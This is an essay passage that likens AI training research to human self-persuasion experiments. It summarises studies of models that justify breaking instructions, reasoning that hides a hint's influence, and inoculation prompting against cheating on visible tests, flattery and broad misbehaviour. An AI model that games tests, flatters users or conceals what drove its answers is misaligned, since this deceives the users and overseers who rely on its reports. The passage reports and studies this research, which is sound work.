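A trained chatbot might also produce arguments for its claims, and people often convince themselves by arguing. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that when models were trained by reinforcement learning to behave in ways that their later instructions forbade, they increasingly wrote plausible justifications for breaking those instructions.

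In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) examined how a model can reach an answer before it produces an argument for it. They gave three smaller models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a label marking one option as correct, or a reply already written into the model's side of the conversation, which the model then had to explain. If a model switched to the hinted option, they classified its reasoning as motivated.

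They trained probes to predict these switches from the models' internal representations. The probes could do so before the model had written any reasoning, which suggests that the hint had often settled the answer in advance. In two of the three models, other probes could identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning with more than 86% accuracy, even though the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Halfway through the reasoning, probes could hardly identify it.

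Models were most likely to switch answers when they had to explain an answer placed in their own reply. The Swedes in the choice blindness experiments similarly gave reasons for political opinions they had never expressed. The models also resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them more often on common-sense questions, just as people deceive themselves more easily about vague matters than exact ones.

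But a model that is unsure of an answer has good reason to follow an expert's hint, though it would be more honest to mention the expert in its explanation. And Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted which answer a model would give, not whether it represented that answer as true. Their results show that a model can write an argument for a conclusion it has already reached, but not that writing the argument makes the model believe the conclusion, as self-persuasion would require.

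### Asking for the bad behaviour

Bad behaviour learned in training spreads less if the training prompt asks for it. Two groups reported this in 2025 and called the method inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programming answers that cheated by passing the one visible test without solving the problem. When each training question also asked for code that would pass only that test, the model cheated less after the request was removed than a model trained without it. They found similar effects for flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

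Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without added instructions, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then repeated training known to cause broad misbehaviour, but told the model in each example that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model still learned the specific habit, such as writing insecure code, but misbehaved far less elsewhere.

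Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. The arithmetic is easy to see when a model chooses between two replies. Training on one of them pushes the model toward it in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that reply. If a model would cheat 2% of the time without the instruction, the push is 0.98. If the instruction raises this to 90%, the push is only 0.10. (These percentages are invented.)

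Several results support this explanation. An instruction worded much like the effective one, but without mentioning the bad behaviour, didn't help. In four of five comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training gave more protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the instructions protected the model even though none of them had made it cheat beforehand, which is a problem for the explanation. They may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the test.

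These results resemble the 1959 payment experiment, though this is an interpretation that neither group set out to test. An instruction to cheat gives a model's cheating an outside explanation, as the $20 did for the students' lie, and the cheating then changes the model less. Festinger's theory also predicts less change when the outside reason is stronger, which fits the correlations Wichers and colleagues found.

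The comparison fits Bem's version of the idea better than Festinger's, because Tan and colleagues' explanation doesn't require discomfort. They propose that a model trained on bad answers learns that it is malicious, unless the instruction gives another reason for the answers. Bem's observers reasoned in much the same way when they discounted praise from a student who had been paid $20.

However, the effect seems more dependable in these models than in people. In the 39-laboratory replication, an experimenter's instruction didn't protect students' opinions from change. That study also measured opinions, whereas the model research measured whether models picked up a habit. A model that no longer cheats unprompted may or may not have changed what it represents as true.

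How well the method works also depends on the exact instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that telling a model to "behave" as if a user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond" as if it was. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to produce the bad behaviour in an untrained model, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. An outside reason works only if the model acts on it. Tan and colleagues found, for example, that an instruction based on an invented fact worked only after they taught the model that fact.

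The instruction also does not keep the behaviour out of the model entirely. Tan and colleagues found that their protected models still misbehaved broadly when a later prompt described them only as writing insecure code. The models had learned to misbehave in some circumstances and not others. Similarly, a salesperson who lies only when she is earning commission may never give her friends the figure of 90.
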